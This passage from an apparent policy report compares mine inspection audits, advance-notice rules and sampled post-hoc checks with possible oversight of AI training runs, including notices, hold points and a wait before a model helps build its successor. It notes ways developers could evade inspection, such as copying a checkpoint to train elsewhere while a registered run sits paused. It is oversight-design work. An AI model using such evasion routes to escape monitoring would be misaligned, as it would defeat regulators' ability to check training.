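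The 2023 audit covered fiscal years 2018 to 2021, when MSHA again reported completing all or nearly all of its mandatory inspections. The auditors estimated that it had missed at least 1,589 inspections at 1,154 mines. For 982 of these, an attempted inspection at an idle mine had cancelled the requirement to inspect. In nine cases, there was neither an inspection nor an idle visit that could cancel the requirement. The system listed the other 598 as completed, but the inspector had recorded either no time on site or less than an hour in total. A full inspection of those mines often took 8 to 40 hours. The auditors thought that most of these inspectors had found the mine idle and not corrected the entry.

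MSHA's leaders disputed the count because they considered a visit to an idle mine a substitute for an inspection. The auditors replied that nobody inspects the mine on such a visit. The auditors' argument is stronger, at least for mines where people worked on other days. Of 3,233 surface mines that were intermittent throughout the four years, 176 went two or more years in a row with idle visits and no inspection.

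The total of 1,589 doesn't show whether inspection had improved since 2011, because the earlier audit counted metal and nonmetal mines in one year and the later one counted inspections at all mines over four years. More importantly, the later audit provides the least information about mines that open and close. When the auditors searched for cancelled and missed inspections, they left out more than 9,000 mines whose status had changed, because they found the records too unreliable to recalculate the inspections those mines were due.

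The auditors found many working mines in classes that receive no visits. Operators had reported a total of more than 1.7 million hours of work at ten "new" mines and more than 195,000 at 57 "abandoned" ones. They had also reported 92 accidents or injuries, some fatal, at mines in these classes. Many of the operators must have started work without notifying MSHA, or MSHA must have ignored their notices. The auditors found only one violation for failing to report a start among 69 mines in these classes.

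The ten new mines were in American Samoa, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. Hantz, the OIG's head of audit, reported in 2024 that MSHA had 51 mines on record there and had never done a mandatory inspection at any of them. It had listed 49 as new, although its staff had visited 33 mines in the territories in 2016 and issued about 1,050 hazard notices. The notices carried no penalty and required no follow-up. A senior official told the auditors that the mines would stay classed as new until there was money to inspect them. In December 2023, staff changed 46 of them to abandoned without visiting them or checking their reported hours. MSHA's website does not accept hours from abandoned mines, so when one operator tried to report in April 2024, it could not submit the evidence that its mine's status was wrong.

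In 2011, the auditors found no deliberate manipulation. In 2024, they concluded that some headquarters and district staff knew the status was wrong and that it removed the duty to inspect. MSHA reported a 100% completion rate for fiscal year 2023. The motive seems to have been a shortage of money rather than a wish to favour operators. But as Hantz points out, an honest figure below 100% would have given MSHA a case for a larger budget.

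Wayne Palmer, the current head of MSHA, told a House committee that the agency completed its mandatory inspections in 2025, carrying out 20,054 at 12,289 mines, an average of 1.6 per mine. Visiting each mine twice would have taken 24,578 inspections, and underground mines require more than two visits. His claim can be correct only if many of the mines were intermittent or spent part of the year in an uninspected class, so it depends on the same classifications that the auditors had criticised.

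The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Black Lung Priorities for Appropriations Sign On Letter FY27* (2026), an advocacy letter, reports that MSHA has lost about 200 employees, a tenth of its staff, and that the total number of inspections fell by 5%. MSHA could still have completed its mandatory inspections, because the total also includes spot checks and follow-up visits. Safety+Health reported that in January 2026 the inspector general still listed completing mandatory inspections among the agency's challenges.

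By November 2024, MSHA had satisfied the Department of Labor OIG on only 2 of the 11 recommendations from the 2023 audit. An undated listing shows that the OIG has closed the recommendation to publish the number of idle visits each year, but not the one to require more than one idle visit before cancelling an inspection. The auditors suggested requiring two or three. That would help at mines that are open on most days, but three visits to a mine that works one day in ten would still all find it idle 73% of the time. MSHA would probably achieve more by asking each intermittent mine at the start of the year for its planned working days, which the auditors say it has not done.

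### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI regulator would also have to decide which activities are due an inspection, and developers would have similar room to dispute its decisions. A company could describe a training run as an experiment, or as paused, much as a mine can be new or idle. MSHA's experience suggests defining such classes by something measurable, such as chip-hours, and treating a run as fully active until there is evidence that it belongs in a class that needs less inspection. The 2023 audit similarly recommended that staff be allowed to depart from the criteria for mines only to inspect more often.

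A minimum duration like MSHA's would be a bad rule to copy, because nine of the eleven runs in the first section's table lasted less than 45 days. Quarterly reports of chip-hours would be a useful cross-check, as reported hours have been in mining, but they would come too late to stop anything. Under MSHA's deadlines, a developer could finish an 80-hour run on 4 January and not report it until 15 April.

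An AI regulator could require notices of starting with little change to the mining rule, but it would have the same difficulty enforcing them. A mine operator who gives no notice can usually start digging anyway. The reopening rule for coal is stronger because the operator cannot lawfully begin work until the mine has been inspected.

An AI regulator should also count failed visits separately from the start. Reaching a data centre between two runs is like visiting an idle mine. The regulator could publish four figures: the inspections that the law requires before any reductions, those removed because of status, the failed attempts, and the completed inspections. MSHA's 100% figure combined all four. The regulator also needs a separate rule for refusals, because under MSHA's policy, no inspection is due for a period in which an operator turns an inspector away. The operator receives a citation,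 and a second refusal brings an order that shuts the mine. A developer with three days left in a run might accept the citation to avoid being inspected.

The comparison is weakest where it depends on a mine staying in one place. An inspector who finds a quarry empty can return next month. Portable plants are a partial exception, and MSHA inspectors sometimes travel to a plant's old location because nobody has reported the move. MSHA gives the identification number to the plant rather than the pit, and one quarterly report covers the hours worked at all its pits. An AI regulator could likewise register the training project instead of the data centre, so that the project keeps its number when it changes cloud providers.

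A rock crusher can be in only one place at a time, but a developer can copy a checkpoint, leave the registered run paused for the inspector, and continue training from the copy on other chips elsewhere. Closing a coal mine until an inspection is complete works because miners have to be inside to remove the coal. To stop a training run the same way, the regulator would also have to control access to the chips or know where every copy of the weights had gone.

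Injury reports helped show that mines listed as idle or abandoned were working, sometimes years after MSHA had misclassified them. AI training lacks this kind of evidence because a secret training run normally hurts nobody in the data centre, so there would be no accident report.

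## Advance notice of temporary work and of training runs

Mine operators must notify MSHA before they start work, but can do so the same morning. Regulators of some other kinds of temporary work require notice days or weeks ahead and set rules for what happens when the plan changes. Any such scheme must specify what work requires notice, how early the notice must arrive, what it contains, how the sender amends and closes it, and what the regulator may do before work begins. The rules for asbestos removal, portable radioactive sources, chemical production and military exercises differ on these points, and a scheme for AI training runs could borrow from each.

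### Asbestos removal and portable radioactive sources

An asbestos job may last only a few days, and an inspector who arrives afterwards can't see how the crew did it. In the US, 40 CFR 61.145, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies enforce, requires the owner or contractor to inspect a building for asbestos before renovating or demolishing it. Renovation requires advance notice if it will disturb at least 80 metres of asbestos on pipes, 15 square metres on other parts of the building, or 1 cubic metre of material that nobody could measure in place. Demolition requires notice even if the inspection finds no asbestos, so an owner can't avoid it by reporting that the building has none. Residential buildings with four or fewer homes are mostly exempt.

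The sender must mail or deliver the notice at least 10 working days before the work begins. The notice names the owner and contractor, describes the building, and gives the estimated amount of asbestos, the removal method, the disposal site, and the start and finish dates. If the amount of asbestos changes by 20% or more, the sender must update the notice. Work may begin only on the declared start date. A contractor who wants to start earlier must give a new notice at least 10 working days ahead, and one who is running late must send the new date by the original start date. An inspector who visits the site on the declared day should therefore find people working, which US mine inspectors often could not count on.

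The rule also limits owners' ability to avoid the threshold by dividing work into small pieces. For unscheduled minor repairs, the owner must predict the total for the coming calendar year, compare it with the threshold, and give notice before the year begins. In an emergency, the owner can give notice as late as the next working day, but must state the date and hour of the event and explain why the work couldn't wait. The definition of an emergency is broad, since it includes work needed to avoid an "unreasonable financial burden".

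The EPA doesn't have to approve the work, so a contractor who has sent the notice can begin on the declared date without hearing back. This takes little effort from either side, but it does nothing about a contractor who sends no notice. California partly addresses this problem by forbidding cities and counties to issue a demolition permit until the applicant provides a copy of the asbestos notice.

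The rule for portable radioactive sources gives officials more control. Industrial radiographers use these sources to photograph welds, and a job can take a single night. Most US states license this work themselves under agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under 10 CFR 150.20, a company licensed by one of these states can also work where the NRC is the regulator, for up to 180 days a year on land. At least three days before its first such job of the year, it must file a form listing the places, dates and sources, along with a copy of its licence and a fee. If it later wants to change the location, material or type of work, it must file an amended form and request approval.

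An NRC regional office can waive the three days' notice in an emergency, but the company has to contact the office, get permission, and file the papers within three days. This is a better model for AI than the asbestos exception because an official has to agree before the work starts.

### Chemical production and military exercises

Part VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex covers chemicals that have some industrial use but could also help make weapons, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Governments must declare a plant site if one of its plants handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year, from 1 kilogram for the most sensitive chemical to 1 tonne for thiodiglycol. They must declare each year's plans at least 60 days before the year begins, including the periods in which they expect production, and report on the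 year's activities within 90 days of its end.

Orders can arrive after the annual declaration, so Part VII requires governments to declare any additional activity at least five days before it begins. There is no exception for urgent orders. US companies must tell their own government 15 days ahead, which leaves time to check the declaration and pass it on. International inspectors must give 48 hours' notice of a routine visit, so after a five-day declaration they would have about three days to decide and travel, and could in principle arrive for the first day of production.

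The Vienna Document 2011 is a political agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A state must notify the others at least 42 days before an exercise involving at least 9,000 troops or certain numbers of tanks, artillery pieces or other equipment. It must also invite observers if the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops. If the troops involved get no advance warning of an exercise, the state has to give notice only when they begin, and it need not admit observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

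Russia has relied on this exception for very large exercises. On 26 February 2014, as Russian forces moved to seize Crimea, Russia began a surprise readiness check that its defence minister said involved about 150,000 troops. Western governments argue that such exercises take long preparation and that Russia uses the exception to hide them. Russia maintains that the document permits surprise checks. The wording alone gives it some support, because the exception depends on what the troops knew, not their commanders, and sets no maximum size. An exception for "unplanned" training runs would have the same flaw if it depended on whether the engineers expected the run.

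A second dispute is over how to count troops. Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, some 300 below the level that requires observers. Western estimates started at around 40,000, but they included simultaneous exercises elsewhere in Russia that Russia treated as separate. So whether Russia broke the rule depends largely on what counts as one exercise.

| Notice | Minimum lead time | When it can be shorter | If the plan changes |
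|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos removal or demolition | 10 working days | Emergencies: by the next working day | Update if the amount changes by 20%; new start date in writing |
| Radioactive sources | 3 days before the first job of the year | Emergencies, if the NRC agrees first | Request approval for new places, materials or work |
| Chemical production | 60 days before the year begins | Additional plans: 5 days | A further declaration for additional activity |
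| Military exercises | 42 days | No warning to the troops: when they begin | Exercise becomes open to observers after 72 hours |

Little good evidence exists on how many people comply with these rules, since a regulator can count late notices but not missing ones. Late chemical declarations were common enough that the Executive Council of the convention's implementing body urged governments, in a 2007 decision, to submit them on time. The NRC has cited companies that brought radioactive sources into its territory and never filed the form, but the rate of non-filing can't be worked out from these cases. The mine audits come closest to measuring how often notices are missing, because the auditors had reported hours as a second source.

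### What a notice of a training run would contain

Advance notice of a training run makes each visit far more useful. If an inspector visits on four random days a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during an 8-day run is 8.5%. If the developer has declared the run's dates truthfully, the inspector needs only one visit and can choose the day without revealing it.

A compute threshold for single runs would be the simplest trigger for advance notice, but it would miss some important runs. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1 took about 41,000 chip-hours, or roughly $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations at the speed of the Apertus training run. That is 1/200 of $10^{25}$, the lower of the two thresholds in AI laws. The run mattered because it started from a model that had already taken about 2.8 million chip-hours to train.

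A better trigger would require notice when the finished model, counting all the models it descends from, will have taken at least $10^{24}$ operations and the new training adds at least $3 \times 10^{22}$, or about 27,000 chip-hours. R1 meets both conditions. The fine-tuning runs in *MoE$^2$-LoRA*, at no more than 24 chip-hours each, fall short of the second by a factor of a thousand. A percentage would work less well as the second condition, because 1% of a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations is $10^{24}$, enough for 20 stages the size of R1's. Even with the fixed amount, some harmful runs would need no notice, because removing a model's safety training can take far less computation.

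Counting ancestors deals with a developer who divides a run into consecutive parts, but not with one who trains several models side by side and merges them, or who adds many small stages that each stay under $3 \times 10^{22}$. To cover these cases, the regulator could borrow the annual total from the asbestos rule and add up all the training in one project over a year, including merged branches. The Zapad dispute suggests defining "project" before anyone has a reason to argue about the definition. One workable definition is all training that contributes to the same weights, whichever company or data centre carries it out.

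The table sets out what the notice could contain and how an inspector might check each part.

| Part of the notice | What the developer declares | What an inspector can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Project and run numbers, person in charge | Earlier notices for the project |
| Starting point | Random weights, or a commitment to the parent model's weights | The parent model's closing report |
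| Planned compute | Expected and maximum operations | Chips, speed and dates |
| Cluster | Number and type of chips, site, cloud provider | The provider's records |
| Dates | First and last day, planned pauses | Bookings and electricity use |
| Purpose | Pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the abilities it should improve | Tests of the finished model, staff interviews |
| Records | What the developer will keep, where, and for how long | A sample request during the run |

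A regulator could spot some errors from the notice alone. The formula in the first section links the number of operations, the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, so a developer can't choose all four freely. Suppose a notice declares $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations on 10,000 chips of the kind used in that section, running at 40% of capacity. The run should take 23 days. If the developer has booked the chips for 60 days, the cluster could perform about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the regulator should ask what the other 37 days are for.

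Ten working days seems a reasonable lead time for a large run. The developer has to book thousands of chips in advance anyway, and an agency needs a few days to read the notice, ask questions and arrange a visit. That notice period would be too long for a fine-tuning run that fixes a security flaw customers are already exposed to. A waiver like the NRC's would suit that case, limited to runs below a set size so that nobody could use it for a flagship model.

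The number of notices is a more serious problem for the regulator than for developers. If the form takes 20 minutes, as MSHA estimates for its own form, a company with 200 runs a year would spend about 67 hours on notices. But an agency receiving 200 notices from each of 20 companies would have 4,000 to read, and it might treat them as MSHA treated some of its records. A single notice could cover a planned series of similar small runs, with a limit on their combined compute. The developer would give individual notice only of runs that would exceed the limit or that had a different purpose.

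Developers would also object that the notice exposes trade secrets. A rival who knew the size and dates of a run could guess when the next model would appear and how strong it might be. The regulator needs to know the compute, cluster and dates in advance, so it would have to keep them confidential and publish only totals. It doesn't need the training data or the model's design until it has a question about them. The developer could file a cryptographic commitment to a detailed plan and show the plan only if an inspector asks. But the regulator couldn't use the commitment to decide whether the run should start, because it doesn't reveal what the plan contains.

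When the run ends, the developer would file a closing report within a fixed time, perhaps another 10 working days. The report would give the actual dates, operations and chip-hours, including failed attempts, and commitments to the final weights and any checkpoints the developer kept. Abandoned runs would also need a closing report, because otherwise the regulator would end up with a list of runs that might be paused, finished or never started, much like MSHA's list of "new" mines.

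None of these checks would catch a developer who sends no notice, because they only show whether the declared runs are consistent with each other. The regulator needs a second source of information that doesn't depend on the developer's notice, and the most obvious is the cloud provider renting out the chips. California's permit rule suggests requiring a notice number before a provider can release a large block of chips. A missing notice would then stop the run, rather than being an offence that somebody has to discover. A developer with its own data centre has no such provider, so the regulator would need meters there or some other check.

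### A run that outgrows its notice

Developers often don't know a run's final size at the start. Results may be good enough to justify more training, or a new batch of chips may arrive. The notice should therefore give both an expected and a maximum size, with a rule for exceeding the maximum.

In this example, the run of $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations on 10,000 chips has that same amount as its declared maximum, and the law requires an outside safety check before any model passes $10^{25}$. As with asbestos, the developer must amend the notice when the planned amount rises by at least 20%. The developer must also amend it for any change that takes the plan past a legal threshold. The run may go 20% over its declared maximum, to $9.6 \times 10^{24}$, but no further until 10 working days after the amendment.

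The cluster performs about $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations a day. On day 12, with $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ done, the team likes the results and decides to continue to $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. It sends an amended notice that day, and the waiting period ends on day 26. If the cluster stays the same size, the run reaches its temporary limit on day 28, so it doesn't have to stop for the waiting period. The regulator has those two weeks and about three more days to arrange the safety check before the model passes $10^{25}$.

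Suppose the team also doubles the cluster to 20,000 chips on day 12. The run reaches the limit on day 20 and has to wait about six days. If the check takes no longer than that, the run finishes on day 34 instead of day 28. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving the chips idle would cost about $5.9 million, compared with roughly $21 million for all the computing in the run. The developer could reduce that cost by giving the chips other work, but it still has a strong reason to amend the notice early. Adding chips should require an amendment even if the planned total stays the same, because doubling the cluster halves the regulator's time to act.

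The closing report should show about 10.4 million chip-hours, compared with the 5.6 million implied by the original notice. If the developer never sent the amendment, the provider's bill would show the difference, though probably after the run had ended.

A developer could avoid amendments by declaring a very high maximum every time. To discourage this, the regulator can apply the duties that come with the declared maximum. A developer who declares $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ would then have to arrange the safety check from the start, which is what the regulator wants. Declaring too little is more dangerous. If many notices fell just below a threshold, as the 12,700 troops declared for Zapad did, the regulator would have good reason to visit those runs first.

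### Holding a run until somebody has checked

A notice gives the regulator time to act but doesn't by itself authorise it to stop anything, whereas a hold point does. The regulator has to decide what happens if it fails to respond in time. Work goes ahead under the asbestos rule but waits under the rule for reopening coal mines. Waiting is safer, but it means that staff shortages at the agency delay the industry. For AI, it might be best to let most runs start automatically after the notice period and require explicit approval only for the largest.

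Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed several hold points in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a post of 30 November 2026. He rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down. His outline for a US law would apply to companies at or near the frontier of AI capability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the relevant passages and responds to them for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development.

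One proposal would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), the monitoring of its actions, and security. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, Anthropic has already started making such assessments. The requirement is a weak hold point if the company only has to finish a document. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the requirement but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for California law and another of its own.

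Amodei would also let the government use a defined administrative process to block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The government could block a run before it started only if it knew the run was coming. The passage on risk assessments that Lifland quotes sets no lead time, so a law based on it would need to require something like the advance notice described above. Otherwise, a company could complete its assessment and begin training on the same day.

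Critics disagree about whether regulators could use the power well. Common Dreams (2026) reports an argument by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. Lifland shares their doubts about the science but still wants the government to have the power, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

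The difficulty is greatest for a hold before training, when there is no model to test. At that stage, an inspector can check the data centre's security, the monitoring plan and the previous model's results. A hold partway through training would allow tests of a checkpoint. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a version based on capability, which Amodei suggested in an earlier essay in September. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, the developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing it further. The developer would have to pause and test often enough to notice when the model reached that level.

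### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

The waiting period comes after training. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. For an initial 60 to 90 days, his proposed law would stop companies from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

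Anthropic will try a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security research is exempt. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

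The length of the wait matters a great deal for inspection. Suppose visits are 91 days apart and the run lasts 8 days. With a 90-day wait, at least one visit must fall between the start of training and the model's first use in building a successor, even if the developer knows the dates. With a 60-day wait, the chance of a visit in that period is 75% if the developer ignores the schedule and zero if it starts training just after a visit. With a 14-day wait, the chance is 24% or zero, so either advance notice or an evaluator who is already there is needed. Even the longest wait delays only one use of the model and wouldn't stop somebody from stealing the weights in the meantime.

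The waiting period would slow AI development by less than its length might suggest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would delay that level by the full 84 days only if research stopped completely during each wait.

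Lifland used the same group's model to estimate delays to different milestones. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. Both estimates are well below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

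Lifland's figures also depend on the wait applying to every incremental improvement. The proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could release many small improvements internally and claim that none was significant. This resembles the problem of divided training runs, but with capability instead of compute. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would stop small improvements from adding up unnoticed.

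The rule also needs to define when the wait starts. Developers can use a checkpoint for research before training ends, so a wait counted only from the end of all training would leave that earlier use unrestricted. A wait counted from the end of pretraining could expire before reinforcement learning had made the model much more capable. A better rule would ban the restricted use from the first checkpoint and start the wait when the developer files a commitment to the final weights in its closing report.

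Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, objects that nobody has said who will check the 14 days. Anthropic decides whether research counts as safety or capabilities work and, according to the commentary, has not promised to log which jobs used the new model. A log of each job that called the model, who ran it and its stated purpose would make the trial much easier to verify, because an evaluator could examine a sample. The hard cases would be jobs with two purposes, such as building a tool that finds errors in training code and so speeds up both safety and capabilities research.

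Tech Trenches makes a similar objection to Anthropic's other announcement, that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Outsiders never saw the November date and will not see the run begin. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An advance notice would have settled whether the date moved, because Anthropic would have filed the November date in October and amended it when the plan changed, as an asbestos contractor has to do.

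## How other sectors check short activities after they end

Even an agency that receives advance notice of every activity can attend only a few. Regulators of nuclear fuel plants, safety laboratories, fishing boats and elite sport have worked within this limit for decades. They leave most activity unwatched and later check part of it against records, recordings or samples. In three of these sectors, people have falsified the evidence, and those cases show what a late check depends on.

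### Nuclear fuel plants

A fuel fabrication plant receives enriched uranium in cylinders and turns it into fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that power a reactor. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have to confirm that none of the uranium goes missing. On any visit they can count what is in the store, but many of the cylinders and assemblies that passed through since the last visit are no longer there.

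In the early 1980s, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US worked out how to check this traffic without keeping inspectors at the plant. The operator records the uranium content of each item in a "mailbox", a secure electronic log that it can't change afterwards, and keeps the item on site for an agreed holding time. Inspectors arrive on random dates, open the mailbox and measure a random sample of the items. The IAEA calls these visits short notice random inspections. It normally gives a week's notice for a routine inspection of low-enriched material, which is long enough for an operator to hide evidence of violations.

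The method depends on the order of events. If the operator could wait for the inspectors before declaring anything, it would give true figures for the items still in the store and false ones for those that had left. With a mailbox, it has to commit to every figure while inspectors might still pick any of the items, so each false figure carries a risk. Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, give three conditions for drawing conclusions from such a sample:

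- Every item must be available for selection.
- The operator must declare an item's contents before knowing which items the inspectors will check.
- The operator must not alter an item between learning that inspectors have chosen it and the measurement itself.

If all three hold, the sample also supports conclusions about items that the plant made and shipped with no inspector there.

The IAEA tried a mailbox for operator declarations in 1993 at a Westinghouse nuclear fuel plant in South Carolina. The mailbox was a desktop computer in a sealed aluminium box, with its keyboard locked inside and a slot for floppy disks. Each day, staff inserted a disk listing what had arrived and what they had finished and packed, and the computer added its own date. They also faxed the data to Vienna, so the agency had a copy outside the plant. In six months the mailbox recorded about 2,700 entries covering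 some 1,000 fuel assemblies. Staff declared about 80% of the assemblies the day after finishing them and another 15% after three days, a delay that corresponds to weekends.

*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, a 1995 account, describes eight visits that inspectors made without warning. They usually travelled straight from Canada, where the agency has a regional office. On each visit they copied the new mailbox entries, worked out which items should still be there, and compared the result with the plant's own list. They then sealed the items they had picked to prevent tampering before the measurement. The store held about 160 assemblies on average, of which about 24 were still within the holding time. Inspectors checked about three of those 24 with a gamma-ray detector and about two with a more precise neutron device.

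The plant was supposed to hold assemblies in the store for seven days, later reduced to four, but production needs took priority. About 20% of assemblies left within four days and 40% within seven. The inspectors also found mismatches between the mailbox and the store, some caused by data errors and others by items that moved during the visit or were out of reach. They had to resolve these by checking source documents and questioning staff. The test showed that the procedure works in a busy plant, but not how well it detects cheating, because nobody at Westinghouse was trying to cheat.

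A rough calculation suggests that the chance of catching a single false entry was low. Even if the plant had always kept assemblies for seven days, eight visits would have covered at most 56 of about 180 days, and the inspectors measured about a fifth of the assemblies they could have chosen. Any particular assembly would therefore have had about a 6% chance of being measured. The chance of catching at least one false entry rises with the number of false entries, and Fishbone and colleagues argue that random visits are much more effective than the same number of scheduled ones even when the chance of detection is small.

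A longer holding time can replace some visits, just as surviving evidence does in the formula for the detection window. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated combinations of holding time and visits for a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium. They aimed for a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA treats as significant in low-enriched material.

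| Visits a year | Holding time | Visits × days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 192 |
| 10 | 20 days | 200 |
| 14 | 14 days | 196 |
| 18 | 11 days | 198 |

The number of visits multiplied by the holding time stays close to 200, so halving the visits roughly doubles how long the operator must keep its cylinders. Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 visits would suit both the operators, who dislike long holds, and the agency, which dislikes frequent trips.

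Inspectors can't use the mailbox to detect material that the operator never enters. In an example from Boyer and colleagues, an operator who has understated the plant's capacity by 20% uses the spare capacity to enrich undeclared uranium and has a significant quantity after 19 days. Inspectors have no entry to check, so they must arrive while the undeclared cylinders are connected, and they need 13 random visits a year for a 50% chance of doing so. Even then, the operator could disconnect the cylinders while the inspectors walk from the gate. Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed cameras that the IAEA could switch on when it announces a visit. A mailbox for training runs would also miss any run that the operator didn't enter.

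Two plants could also lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA can deal with this by inspecting both at once, or by visiting at short notice on random dates, so that neither plant knows when it needs to borrow. Japan has routinely used short-notice random inspections (SNRIs) since 1998. In *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*, Osabe and Okamura hoped that SNRIs would reduce the number of interim inspections.

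### Laboratory safety studies

Before a company can sell a pesticide or a medicine, it usually has to give regulators laboratory safety studies. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for running and recording these studies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) maintains the rules so that its members can accept each other's results. GLP followed a scandal in the 1970s, when US officials found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory, had replaced dead animals without recording it and reported tests it had never carried out.

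Under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the laboratory writes a plan before each study and archives it afterwards with the raw data, specimens and final report. It also keeps a master schedule of all its studies. Quality assurance staff, who work for the laboratory but take no part in the study, watch some of the work and check that the report reflects the data. They can attend the critical phases of a two-year animal study, but a test of whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria takes only a few days, and a busy laboratory may run hundreds of them a year.

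OECD's *Application of GLP Principles to Short Term Studies* (1999) interprets the rules of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) for short-term studies, which GLP defines as studies of short duration that use routine techniques. Instead of watching every such study, quality assurance staff can inspect the process by observing the procedure at intervals on whichever study is under way. Many studies therefore go unobserved. Each final report lists the inspections that took place and their dates, so a regulator can see whether anyone watched that particular study.

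Inspecting one study instead of all of them saves a great deal of effort, but the inspection is evidence about the others only if they resemble it. All the studies have to use the same procedure, equipment and training, and nothing important can change before the next inspection. Staff also have to work the same way when nobody is watching, which is hard to guarantee when the inspector is a colleague standing beside the bench.

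The chance of catching a fault also depends on how many studies it affects. Suppose a laboratory runs 500 short studies a year and quality assurance watches 12 of them, chosen at random. If a badly calibrated instrument spoils every study, the first inspection can reveal it. If staff skip a step in one study out of ten, the chance of seeing it is 72%. If somebody falsifies a single study because the client won't like the result, the chance that quality assurance watches that study is 2.4%. Inspecting a process can therefore catch bad habits and faulty equipment, but it is very unlikely to catch a single deliberate fraud.

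Government inspectors form a second layer. Under OECD guidance, they should inspect laboratories "on a regular, routine basis", and they can audit individual studies by comparing the archived data with the final report. According to OECD's *Frequently asked questions good laboratory practice* (2014), they can also ask for the types and dates of quality assurance inspections. They normally don't read the internal reports of those inspections, because staff might write less frankly if they expected an outside reader. This leaves the authority less able to judge whether quality assurance is any good.

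A study audit can also fail if the raw data are false. In the early 1990s, US prosecutors charged the owner and employees of Craven Laboratories, a Texas company that measured pesticide residues, with falsifying notebook entries and manipulating instruments by hand to produce the results they wanted. An auditor who compared those notebooks with the final reports might have found no discrepancies.

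For AI, process inspection might suit a developer that runs the same fine-tuning procedure every week on slightly different data. An inspector could watch a few of these runs and check from the records that the others used the same code and settings. Process inspection would suit a flagship training run much less, because the developer changes the design from one model to the next and those changes may produce a dangerous ability.

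### Fishing trips

A fishing trip may last days or weeks, and no inspector sees what the crew catches or throws back. Fisheries agencies therefore collect reports before and after the boat lands its catch. In the European Union, the captain of a larger boat generally has to notify the authorities at least four hours before reaching port and file a landing declaration within 24 hours of unloading. During the trip, a satellite unit sends the boat's position to the authorities, typically every hour or two, and the captain can't revise those positions later. They show where the boat went, and its speed suggests when it was fishing, but they don't show what it caught.

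The agency relies on the captain's logbook for that. It can compare the fish that the crew lands with sales records, but discarded fish never reach port, so some fleets carry cameras. Emery et al. (2019) describe the usual system as several cameras and gear sensors connected to a computer, which stores the footage on a hard drive on board. Analysts on shore later watch footage of all the fishing, or a sample of it, and compare it with the logbook.

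Australia checks fishing logbooks against a sample of camera footage. In the fisheries covered by its programme, every boat above a minimum level of fishing must have cameras that work 95% of the time, according to EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*. Analysts review a random selection of hauls, commonly about 10%, and report any discrepancy with the logbook to the fisheries authority. As with the mailbox, the crew fills in the logbook first, without knowing which hauls the analysts will watch.

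Inspectors also have to spread the sample across trips. Under a design that US officials examined in 2015 for the New England groundfish fleet, analysts would have reviewed video of about 20% of hauls, roughly the same share as human observers were covering. But observers sailed on only 18% of trips, and a captain can see whether an observer is aboard. Cameras would record every trip, so a captain could not safely discard fish in secret on any of them. Officials would accept the logbook for the whole trip if the reviewed hauls matched it. Otherwise, analysts would watch more hauls before deciding which figures to use. An AI regulator could copy this rule by checking a few segments of each training run, and more wherever the first ones don't match the developer's records.

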